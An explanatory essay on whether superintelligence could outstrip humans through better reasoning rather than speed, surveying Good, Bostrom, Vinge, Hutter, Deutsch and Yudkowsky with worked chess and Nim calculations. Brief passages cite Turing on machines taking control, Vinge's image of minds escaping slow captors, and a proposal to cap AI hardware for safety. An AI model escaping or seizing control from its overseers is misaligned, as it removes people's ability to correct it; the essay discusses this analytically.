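# How superintelligence could leave humans behind through better reasoning, not only faster thinking

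## Ways a machine could exceed human intelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all areas of thought. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the mid-twentieth century, nearly always imagining a machine. The easiest kind to picture thinks like a human, only much faster. But a machine might also think no faster than a person and reason better, by spotting connections that people miss or finding plans that no human planner would reach. Writers disagree about how far better reasoning could put a machine ahead of people, and about what would then happen to people.

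Comparing human and machine intelligence requires a definition that fits both, which IQ does not provide because a score only places a person relative to other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, a dog or a program, and its environment is whatever it acts on and gets information from. A reward signal conveys the goal, much as a trainer uses food to show a dog what counts as success. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they lean heavily towards heads, an intelligent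 player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence measures how good an agent's choices are, but not how fast it thinks. They remark that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence, and conclude that intelligence lies in learning and adapting quickly. In their formal scheme, though, "quickly" means in few rounds of interaction. The agent and environment take turns, and the scheme does not specify how the agent arrives at its move. A program that takes a week for each guess therefore scores the same as one that takes a millisecond, as long as they make the same guesses. Real environments usually keep changing while an agent thinks, so speed has to be considered separately.

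### Good's argument

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, according to a timeline of forerunners in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The British statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. From that point he expected science to advance faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

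*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and its successors would design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which human intelligence would be "left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

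A machine that is better than people at everything is by definition better at designing machines. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can build the first such machine, and on whether each generation finds improvements large enough to keep the process going. Good responded to an objection to the first point from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that, if such a machine were possible at all, doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. He did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two.

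Good was more tentative on the second point. In the earlier essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were superb at retrieving information and translating languages but uninspired "by gifted human standards". He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Good also considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement, and answered that it could improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

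Good's predicted dates for the machine were badly wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made the case for the first third of the twenty-first. Good's misses are a reason to distrust his sense of cost and difficulty, on which his factor of two also rests. They cast less doubt on his claim about what would follow if somebody built the machine.

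Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing an enormous number of operations at once, as the brain does, even though he expected its electronic pulses to run perhaps a million times faster than the brain's. He was not certain, since neurons are unreliable and the brain may use much of its capacity for redundancy that a machine with dependable parts could do without.

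### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a mind beyond the human level could take. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. In a passage quoted at length in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), Bostrom gives the example of an emulation, a working copy of a brain in a computer. At ten thousand times human speed, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis figure is plausible, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of thinking. Bostrom also describes the emulation watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a half-second fall would seem to last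 a little under an hour and a half. At a million times human speed, a working day would contain about a thousand years of intellectual work.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A hundred newspaper reporters can cover an election night that no single reporter could, though they fall far short of this definition. Good had already noticed that machines might work together better than people do, because human committees communicate through speech, which is slow, while machines could link up so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

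A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". A mind could therefore qualify while thinking only as fast as a person. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes this form as able to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks they can do. Similarly, a room full of four-year-olds could not complete a parent's tax return, and adding more children or more time would not help much.

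Two of the three forms have older counterparts. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity" from "strong superhumanity". Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that thinks faster, and corresponds to Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Vinge thought even this would be hard to contain. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way out over years of their own time. Strong superhumanity is more than a faster human-equivalent mind, which makes it an earlier version of quality superintelligence, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He had no separate term for the collective form, but he listed large computer networks that "wake up", together with their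 users, among the routes to superhuman intelligence.

Vinge also thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence. He wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

### What each form could reach

Bostrom held that speed, collective and quality superintelligence suit different tasks, and he called the range of tasks that each form handles well its direct reach. Speed suits a long proof in which every line depends on the one before, while a collective suits a job that splits into independent parts. Some problems may lie beyond human minds altogether, and those call for quality superintelligence.

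*Superintelligence 5* uses the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching together would be only a little faster than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. The same notes suggest that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective could, at least as well, since it can do the parts of a job one after another and loses nothing in communication. Diversity of knowledge looks like an exception, but one fast mind could try varied approaches at different times.

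People disagree about how much extra minds add. One commenter beneath the summary had counted significant advances using four lists, and reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. This would suggest that additional scientists now add almost nothing. Others replied that earlier generations had made the easy discoveries, and one of them, apparently a physicist, described how each experiment on graphene had to be harder than the last. The count was unpublished and, as another participant pointed out, all the proposed explanations fitted the facts. It is also weak evidence about machines, since linked machines would not share the habits of scientific journals and funding bodies.

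The indirect reach of a form of superintelligence is what it could eventually achieve by first building the other forms. A very fast mind could spend centuries of subjective time designing a better one, and a better mind could design faster hardware or organise many copies of itself. Bostrom concluded that all three forms have the same indirect reach. Like Good's argument, this claim relies on designing minds being one of the tasks that minds can do. Even if the three forms have the same reach, they could take different amounts of time to achieve it, and the starting mind must be capable of designing a better one at all. Vinge's doubt that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would add up to any human insight applies to this second condition.

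### The case for speed

Most numerical arguments for machine superiority concern speed, because people know how to calculate it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote Bostrom's comparison, in which neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second and a modern processor runs at about two billion, a ratio of ten million. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent machines would be a mortal danger to humanity, start from similar figures in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to their 2025 book on the subject. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If it takes a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike (the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals), the ten-million-fold advantage falls to ten thousand, so a machine running on 2025 hardware would think ten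 thousand times faster than a person.

The figure of a thousand comes from a deliberately pessimistic model in which hundreds of transistors represent the strength of one neuron's pulse. As the pulse travels, these transistors must change state a thousand times in series, because each change affects the next and no circuitry shortcuts the sequence. A cruder model, in which every neuron is simply on or off and fixed wiring determines the next state, would run at full transistor speed. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that model as unable to learn and probably too coarse to do what a brain does.

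Their estimate covers the passing of a spike but, as they acknowledge, omits the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. They know of no consensus on what that computation takes, and say only that they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps. They mean the estimate to show what physics permits, not to forecast what a full simulation of a neuron would require, and it assumes that people have already worked out which computations to run.

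This kind of calculation covers only the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, not the total amount of work. Trazzi and Yampolskiy caution that clock speed alone does not characterise a processor's performance and that the brain works far more in parallel than modern chips do, as Good pointed out in 1965. They also cite Bostrom's upper estimate of about 10^17 operations a second for the whole brain. If the true figure were near that, a mind running ten thousand times faster would need around 10^21 operations a second. The speed calculation is therefore decent evidence that slow neurons set no limit for machines, but weak evidence about how fast the first human-like machine would run.

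Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that their figures do not include any improvement in the quality of a machine's thinking. In "Superintelligence", a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms are harder to predict than processing speed and may matter more. Nobody has a unit for measuring these improvements. According to the reading group's notes, it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean.

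Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose making advanced AI safer by holding its hardware to human levels, with a cap on operations per second and tight limits on memory. They concede that this would be insufficient, because a machine held to human speed could still be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking. If they are right, a limit on clock speed would protect people only from superintelligence that comes from speed, which is the easiest form to calculate. It remains an open question whether better thinking alone could put a machine so far ahead that people could not catch up and, if it could, whether such a machine would leave people in control of the resources and decisions their lives depend on.

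## How better thinking differs from faster thinking

### The dog thought experiment

Vinge illustrated strong superhumanity with the example of a sped-up dog. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would teach the animal anything that a person understands, and clearly expected the answer to be no. If he is right, some minds differ in more than speed, and a machine might exceed people in the way that people exceed dogs. Vinge thought that many writers on superintelligence had pictured only a faster human, and that thinking about the stronger kind would lead to better guesses about the future.

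Nobody can run the experiment, so how persuasive it is depends on how confident people feel about the answer. It also assumes, among other things, that the dog's mind keeps the same capacity for the whole thousand years. Later in the same essay, Vinge wrote that after a few thousand years any mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He was discussing human immortality, but the remark applies to the dog too. A mind that cannot grow will eventually run out of new thoughts, so the dog might fail partly because its capacity is fixed. A person who read and wrote for a thousand years would not stay the same in this way.

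For the experiment to be fair, the dog's surroundings must also speed up. If only its mind ran faster, and the thousand years passed in a single day, a ball that spent two seconds in the air would seem to hang there for more than eight days. The dog would learn very little, however clever it was, because almost nothing would happen to it.

Critics have mostly disputed the inference that because people think better than dogs, machines could think better than people in the same way. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. This is close to universality, the claim that any mind able to follow arbitrary rules can, with enough time and memory, compute whatever any other mind can. In a later reply to his critics, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson,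 only intuitions. He had also come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's but would draw on far better unconscious processing. The comparison with dogs is therefore fairly good evidence that thinking can differ in quality as well as speed, but much weaker evidence that a machine could surpass people in quality by a similar margin.

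Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, had put much the same question to a mailing list a few years after Vinge's essay, asking whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if somebody sped it up enough, and whether a dog's would. Sandberg (1997) replied in *Re: Genius dogs*, distinguishing qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He held that speeding up a mind increases only the quantitative kind, so a dog copied into a computer would still be a dog after living for millennia.

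### What changes when a mind speeds up

Sandberg's answer assumes that a faster mind gives the same answers, only sooner, which is true in some circumstances but not others. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) works through the cases by letting an agent and its environment speed up separately.

Hutter first considered a simulated society whose inhabitants and surroundings speed up by the same factor. If the computer's owners double its computing power, the inhabitants think twice as fast, but everything around them also happens twice as fast, so they cannot notice any difference. If they had a window onto the outside world, they would see it slow down, and the people there would seem slower "but not dumber". Hutter concluded that there is no net effect without an external clock.

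Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter gives the example of someone whose colleagues are slow to respond. If they answered faster, that person would get more done and know more when making each decision, so the decisions would improve even though the person thinks no better than before. This improvement presumably has a limit, since an agent with fixed computing power can only process so much information.

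In the remaining case, the closest to a fast machine living among people, the agent speeds up and the world does not. The agent gets less information per hour of its own thinking but has more time to reflect on each observation. Hutter called this reflectiveness a key aspect of intelligence and expected it to lead to better decisions, so here, contrary to Sandberg, extra speed does improve the quality of thinking. He suspected that this improvement also has a limit, though he found it less clear. A doctor who could think for a year about a single blood test would probably read it better than one who had a minute, but neither could learn from it anything that the test did not measure.

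Measured in the environment's time, an agent that thinks faster makes more intelligent decisions. In the agent's own time, the world has slowed down, and its decisions have become better reasoned but less well informed.

Hutter then turned from faster hardware to faster software. Suppose two programs respond identically to every input, but one takes a second and the other takes a minute. Hutter asked whether the faster one is more intelligent and did not answer directly. The two programs score the same under the definition of intelligence he had written with Legg. Legg and Hutter had considered adding a limit on resources to their definition and rejected the idea as "either superfluous, or wrong". They pointed out that nobody would call a rat with human learning and problem-solving abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They still regarded efficiency as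 an important but separate goal for AI research.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) makes the opposite choice. It adapts Legg and Hutter's measure for practical testing and includes an agent's use of resources in its score. This favours efficient agents, so the faster of Hutter's two programs scores higher. Both choices are defensible, because one measures what an agent can do and the other measures what it can do with a given amount of resources. But "more intelligent" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

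Extra computing power improves decisions only if the agent's method can make use of it. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. Hutter wrote that on well-defined search and planning problems, some of them reach the best possible answer in the limit of infinite computation, but that on more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, they level off below it. In his thought experiment, Vinge was in effect claiming that a dog's mind levels off far below human insight.

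Some tasks also have a best possible strategy, which no mind can improve on. Many people know the one for noughts and crosses, and nobody can play more intelligently than they do. Chess has one too, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game, but this takes far too much computation to carry out. If intelligence in general has an upper bound, minds that have reached it can differ only in speed and in the information available to them.

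Hutter argued that if people were already close to the bound, they could record a much faster society, play the recording in slow motion and follow what was going on. If they were far below it, slowing the recording would not be enough. He doubted that people are close to the bound, though he could not rule it out. He observed that people are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs", even if nobody can say exactly what the difference is. This comparison is better evidence than a thought experiment because both species exist, but it does not isolate the quality of thinking either, since a human brain is also much larger than a dog's.

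Hutter wrote that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". Sandberg's two kinds of intelligence are still worth telling apart, but changing one can change the other.

### How much speed good judgement is worth

Even where speed can substitute for quality, it may take a huge increase in speed to match a small improvement in quality. Chess is an example. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described a program that considers every legal move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth, then scores the resulting positions and works back to the most promising first move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about 10^9 positions. Shannon calculated that even at a very optimistic one microsecond per position, the machine would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move, and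 he expected it to play badly.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to analyse positions aloud. In one case the master considered 44 positions and followed one line as far as nine turns. Examining every possibility to that depth would mean considering about 2 × 10^13 positions. The master needed so few because he left out nearly all the possibilities, not because he looked at the board faster than a machine could.

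A simplified calculation quantifies this contrast. If a player considers b moves at every position and looks d turns ahead, the search covers about b^d positions. A player who can examine N positions can therefore look about log N / log b turns ahead. The table gives results for a player like Shannon's machine, the same player a million times faster, and the same player at its original speed but with better judgement.

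| Player | Positions examined | Moves considered at each position | Turns seen ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10^9 | 30 | about 6 |
| A million times faster | 10^15 | 30 | about 10 |
| Original speed, better judgement | 10^9 | 5 | about 13 |
| Speed alone, enough to match the better judgement | 10^19 | 30 | about 13 |

The million-fold speed-up lets a player look only four turns further ahead, because each additional turn multiplies the work by 30. A player whose judgement is good enough to narrow 30 moves to five can look more than twice as far ahead with no extra speed. This narrowing cuts the work to a sixth at each turn, which over thirteen turns reduces it by a factor of about 1.3 × 10^10. To match that by speed alone, the original player would have to run about 10^10 times faster, or 10,000 times faster than the player with the million-fold speed-up.

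The faster players are, the more extra speed it takes to make up for weaker judgement. A player who examines 10^15 positions, and whose judgement narrows the choice to five moves at each, sees about 21 turns ahead. Reaching that depth without this judgement would take more than 10^16 times the speed. This is because, in this model, multiplying speed only adds turns to the depth, while better judgement multiplies the depth.

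The model is simplified. Real positions do not all offer 30 moves, and a player's strength does not rise in exact proportion to how far ahead they see. The calculation also assumes that judgement takes no extra time. If choosing which five moves to consider made every position a thousand times slower to process, the player with judgement would see between eight and nine turns ahead, compared with six for the original player and ten for a player a million times faster. Judgement would have to slow processing by a factor of about 50,000 to eliminate the advantage over the original player.

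A more serious problem is that the model's judgement never makes a mistake. If it kept the best move 95 per cent of the time at each turn, the chance of keeping the best move every time over thirteen turns would be only about a half.

Shannon favoured selective search, in which a chess program examines only the plausible moves, remarking that "a little selection goes a long way", but programmers struggled to make it reliable. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*, identifying implausible moves proved difficult and error-prone, and exhaustive search became very successful from the 1970s onwards. Exhaustive search was helped by alpha-beta, a technique that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At the same search depth, a program with alpha-beta finds an equally good move sooner than one without it, so it resembles the faster of Hutter's two programs. Given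 the same amount of time, though, the program with alpha-beta searches deeper and plays better, and whether to call that speed or quality is largely a matter of taste.

The example therefore shows how much speed good judgement can replace, but not how easily a machine can acquire that judgement. Chess also suits speed unusually well, since the rules are fixed and a program can work out exactly which positions can follow each move. A person planning a business or a war cannot list all the possible moves.

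*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), a theoretical paper, extends the idea beyond games to tasks whose solutions a program can check. A sufficiently general solver could in principle find the best answer to such a task by searching, without having learned anything, but learning shortens the search. The paper proves that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data carries about the solution. Each bit of relevant information can therefore halve the search, and twenty bits can shorten it by a factor of about a million. A speed-up of 10^10 corresponds to about 33 bits, roughly the storage needed for four typed characters.

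On this account, a mind with good judgement has done some of its searching in advance. The division between speed and quality then looks even less fundamental, at least for problems where a solver can recognise the right answer when it finds it. The difference can still be very large in practice, because a small amount of the right knowledge can save more searching than any achievable increase in speed could make up for.

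### The extra-time test

No sharp boundary exists in theory between faster and better thinking, but a reasonable test for particular cases is whether the weaker mind would close the gap if it had any realistic amount of extra time. If it would, the difference is one of speed, and if not, it makes sense to treat the difference as one of quality, even if an absurdly long search would provably have closed the gap.

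Hal Finney (1997) suggested something like this test in the same mailing-list discussion as Sandberg's reply. In *Re: Genius dogs*, he proposed giving an average person hard problems from the tests set by Mensa, the high-IQ society, and unlimited time to solve them, though he worried that cheating might be hard to prevent. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) describes a more systematic test, which starts by interacting very quickly and slows down if the results are poor. It adds that when speed is not part of the ability being tested, as in sorting a list of numbers, the tester has to find suitable lengths of time for showing the material and for working on it. To apply the extra-time test, one would keep slowing down until the weaker mind's results stopped improving, and count any remaining gap as a difference in quality.

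The test needs a numerical limit on how much extra time is realistic. A forty-year career contains about 10,000 working days, so one person can spend at most about 10,000 times as long on a problem as somebody who solves it in a day. In the chess example, the original player takes about 16 minutes over a move. It could match the million-times-faster player by taking about 32 years, which leaves time for only one such move in a working life. Matching the player with better judgement would take more than 300,000 years a move, so the test counts that gap as a difference of quality, even though enough extra time would eventually close it.

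A difference in speed can still decide who wins, because no opponent will wait 32 years for a move. The test identifies which kind of advantage a mind has, but either kind may make that mind impossible to keep up with in real time.

A slow genius and a fast mind of average ability could each be ahead in different respects, so there would be no useful answer to which is more intelligent overall. The comparison could apply to machines as well as people, since Vinge thought it possible, though far-fetched, that engineers with weak hardware might build a human-equivalent mind that was "literally slow". The fast mind would finish a large pile of routine problems first, but the genius could finish the same pile given longer, so that gap is one of speed. On a problem that only the genius can solve, more time may not help the fast mind. Finney believed that an average person would never arrive at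 general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. That is an opinion, but his proposed experiment could begin to check it.

A large committee is harder to classify as faster or better thinking. If a million copies of the original chess player divided the work perfectly, they would do no better than one player running a million times faster. They would see about ten turns ahead and still play worse than a single player with better judgement. Hutter saw no clear link in general between the number of people involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result. But a committee whose members know different things can have better judgement than most of them, because when one member sees that a move is hopeless, the others need not examine it.

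Committees also show that extra time can correct random mistakes but not a mistake that a thinker keeps repeating. Suppose each of 101 members has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. One person could do equally well by making 101 independent attempts and taking the most common answer, so the committee's advantage is speed. But if a shared misconception leaves each member right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding members or attempts will make it worse.

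By universality, a person with unlimited time could work through the steps of any program with pencil and paper, including a superintelligent one. Bostrom suggested that someone doing this fast enough could count as a superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1997), also in *Re: Genius dogs*, objected that the program would then be the intelligent thing, whoever carried out its steps. Finney agreed, and added that the interesting question is how difficult it would be to create the program. The extra-time test avoids most of this dispute because it covers only what the weaker mind could manage by its own reasoning in a realistic amount of time, without being given the method.

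A gain in quality can also suddenly make a task possible. Shannon mentioned Nim, a game in which players take matches from several piles. A player can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary (using only ones and zeros) and counting the ones in each column. If every total is even, the player about to move will lose if the opponent makes no mistakes. With piles of three, five and six matches, for example, each of the three columns contains two ones, so whoever moves next should lose.

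A player who doesn't know the rule has to search. Ten piles of up to a thousand matches each can form about 3 × 10^23 positions, even ignoring the order of the piles. Checking them all at a billion positions a second would take about nine million years, and doubling the speed would still leave more than four million. A player who knows the rule needs a sheet of paper and a few minutes. Extra speed shortens every task by the same proportion, whereas a better method may cut one task from millions of years to minutes and barely affect most others.

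Nim also exposes an ambiguity in the test, because the person who lacks the rule might discover it. With a few months to play small games and look for patterns, a good mathematician could well find the rule and close the gap. The extra time would have helped by improving the weaker player's method, not by letting a long search finish. This seems the right result, since the better method was within that person's reach. But it means the test has to allow learning, and its result depends on how much the weaker mind can learn in the time. Vinge's thought experiment leaves this out by keeping the dog's mind the same for a thousand years.

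## Whether minds better than human ones are possible

The usual argument that a machine could reason better than people starts from animals, which differ in how well they think as well as how fast. Vinge illustrated the difference with a sped-up dog, which would still think like a dog. Nothing suggests that humans are at the top of the range, so minds better than human ones are probably possible. Since brains are physical objects, engineers might be able to build such a mind.

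Hutter concluded "by extrapolation" that much more intelligent machines are plausible, because dogs are more intelligent than worms, humans are more intelligent than dogs, and he knew of no good argument that humans are close to the top of what biology could produce, let alone software. An extrapolation from so few cases can fail. The step from other animals to humans might have been the last such step possible, or it might have had less to do with reasoning than it seems. Intelligence might also have a ceiling just above people, or it might not be something that can be ranked from bottom to top.

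The claim that minds better than human ones are possible has some direct support. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that human brains are very far from an optimal design. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Many fail the Wason selection task, in which they choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". They tend to pick the vowel and the even number, but only the vowel and the odd number could break the rule. Yudkowsky admitted that no single study establishes how badly designed the mind is, and that his view was an impression from long acquaintance with the field.

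He also said that nobody knows of a reason why improving minds should suddenly become much harder just past the human level. This argument only shifts the burden of proof. The psychological evidence is stronger, because it shows that people make mistakes that machines with far less hardware than a brain can easily avoid.

### Universality and the genius dogs

If universality is true, the step from animals to humans may well have been the last of its kind. A person could in principle run any program by hand, so only speed and memory would separate a human from a superintelligence.

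Bostrom took this idea to a comic extreme in the 1997 exchange about sped-up brains on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would overcome human limits. His recipe for "Cani da Vinci, genius dogs" begins with training twenty poodles to press with a paw in response to coloured lights, which is enough for a dog to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The next step is to copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer, where they run up and down a virtual tape that holds an intelligent program. Because dogs get bored and make mistakes, the output is whatever most of the twenty do, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock.

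Yudkowsky replied within hours that a sped-up brain is superintelligent if intelligence means computing power, but not if it means what he called smartness. Bostrom conceded the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent, not the dogs themselves, and that his message had been rather silly.

Bostrom still defended the claim about people. Finney had asked whether somebody whose mind ran a million times faster would be a superintelligence just by applying "his own native reasoning powers". Bostrom answered yes, provided that the person had enough motivation and had learned a universal intelligence algorithm, a general recipe for intelligent behaviour. This condition concedes most of what Finney was asking about, because the good reasoning then comes from the recipe. Bostrom replied that a smart person might find the recipe in a few months, or even an afternoon, since a method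 that can waste computing power could simulate evolution until a genius appeared. He supposed that nobody had bothered because the result would be practically useless.

Simulating another person's mind by hand would be far too slow to be useful. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second. At the lower figure, someone doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of another person's thinking. If they had started at the Big Bang, they would have reproduced about seven minutes of it by now. Even if they worked a million times faster, each second of thought would take about 32 years.

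A task that would take longer than the age of the universe is impossible in practice, even if it is possible in theory. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) similarly says that all claims that one computer can do whatever another can are true only "if you ignore time". Kelly is sceptical about superhuman machines, and he thinks that people who expect silicon minds to think like humans, only much smarter, have misunderstood universality. Sceptics therefore disagree about which side universality supports.

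### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch makes the more ambitious claim that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if the brain lacks only speed and memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. He expects an artificial intelligence to be a universal explainer too, so it would not differ fundamentally from a person.

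Explaining is more than computing, because somebody has to come up with the explanation. In a radio interview that Jordan (2012) transcribed as *2011-08-29 David Deutsch radio interview on KERA's "Think" with Krys Boyd*, Deutsch said he thinks people do this by guessing at ideas that might be better than the ones they have, then criticising the guesses. He attributed intellectual success to a critical attitude, openness and a desire for truth, and said that no innate ability for it is even possible. He said people had become "universal explanation machines", limited only by the laws of physics. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, written by a supporter, concludes that there is only one type of person, and that more memory and processing speed "can always be added on".

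Some evidence supports Deutsch. People have explained atoms and galaxies with brains that evolved for finding food and getting along with other people. Yudkowsky grants that every future technology anyone can imagine seems to be within the grasp of human abstract thought. As he notes, this is weak evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be no help. People couldn't imagine a technology that was beyond human understanding.

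The main reply to Deutsch is that being able to carry out any computation does not make a mind able to understand everything. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal, never-bored person who cannot learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. With a pencil and an endless paper tape, this person could simulate the brain of John von Neumann, widely reputed to be the cleverest person of his time. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person simulating him would not. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could do the same, so this kind of universality does not distinguish people from mice.

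Yudkowsky says some people "probably" cannot learn linear algebra, but he cites no study. Deutsch could answer that they could learn it with enough interest and better teaching. Their disagreement is partly about the result of an experiment that nobody has run, since it would need a good teacher and unlimited time and patience.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that all general-purpose computers are universal in Deutsch's sense but plainly not equally capable. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, argues that a limit on memory also limits which theories a person can entertain. On this view, a mind with more memory could entertain theories that a mind with less could not.

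A natural response for Deutsch is that people can add to their minds. Another commenter in the same discussion accepts that hardware joined gradually and seamlessly to a brain might become part of the person, and that this future self might understand anything. But he argues that the future self could not come back and explain everything to the present one, just as he could not explain to his kindergarten self what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for semiconductors. The child could learn to move the symbols around but would not know why.

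This response also implies the conclusion it is meant to rebut, because if people have to enlarge their minds before they can understand something, a larger mind is better than an ordinary human one. All that remains of Deutsch's claim is that people could acquire such minds too.

### Finding an idea and following it

Universality is much more plausible as a claim about following ideas than about finding them. Almost anyone can learn the winning rule for the matchstick game Nim in a few minutes, but few people would discover it. Physics students learn general relativity every year, though Finney thought an average person would never have discovered it. A machine could therefore be far better than people at finding ideas, even if people could follow every idea it found. People sometimes learn from ideas that machines have found, but it would take experiments to show how often they could.

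An explanation could be too long for any one person to follow, even if every sentence were clear. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 10,000 working days would get through about 1.2 billion words. A team could divide up a longer explanation. In a 1998 mailing-list debate to which Finney (1998) also contributed, Damien Sullivan remarked that no one person is said to understand a Boeing 747 fully, yet companies build them. But dividing the work helps less when a reader must hold many parts in mind at once to see the point of the explanation.

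Finney concluded that people might make some simple, correct predictions about a superhuman mind even if they could not begin to follow its thoughts. He questioned the common comparison in which such a mind is to people as people are to insects. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids people as large animals, and some of them are trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have done well from living alongside humans.

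In the same debate, Vinge said that human minds copied into computers and sped up "would not become much greater within themselves". He thought that even immortality would not take them beyond "the compass of the original blueprint". Deutsch denies that people have any such blueprint. Schooling supports his view in that it clearly changes what people can think about, but it has not removed the limits on how much they can hold in mind, which favours Vinge.

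### How much of the human lead is culture

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but this may not reflect a huge difference in individual reasoning, because no human could have got there alone. If most of the gap comes from knowledge that people build up over generations, it is weak evidence of how far individual minds can differ.

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success largely to culture. He describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers had not learned the local ways of finding and preparing food. Some groups that became small and isolated lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. Chimpanzees match or beat people on some tests of working memory, and they are better at games in which the best strategy is to play unpredictably. Human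 history also fits Henrich's argument. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, and for about 94 per cent of that time people with much the same brains as ours hunted and gathered. Farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000.

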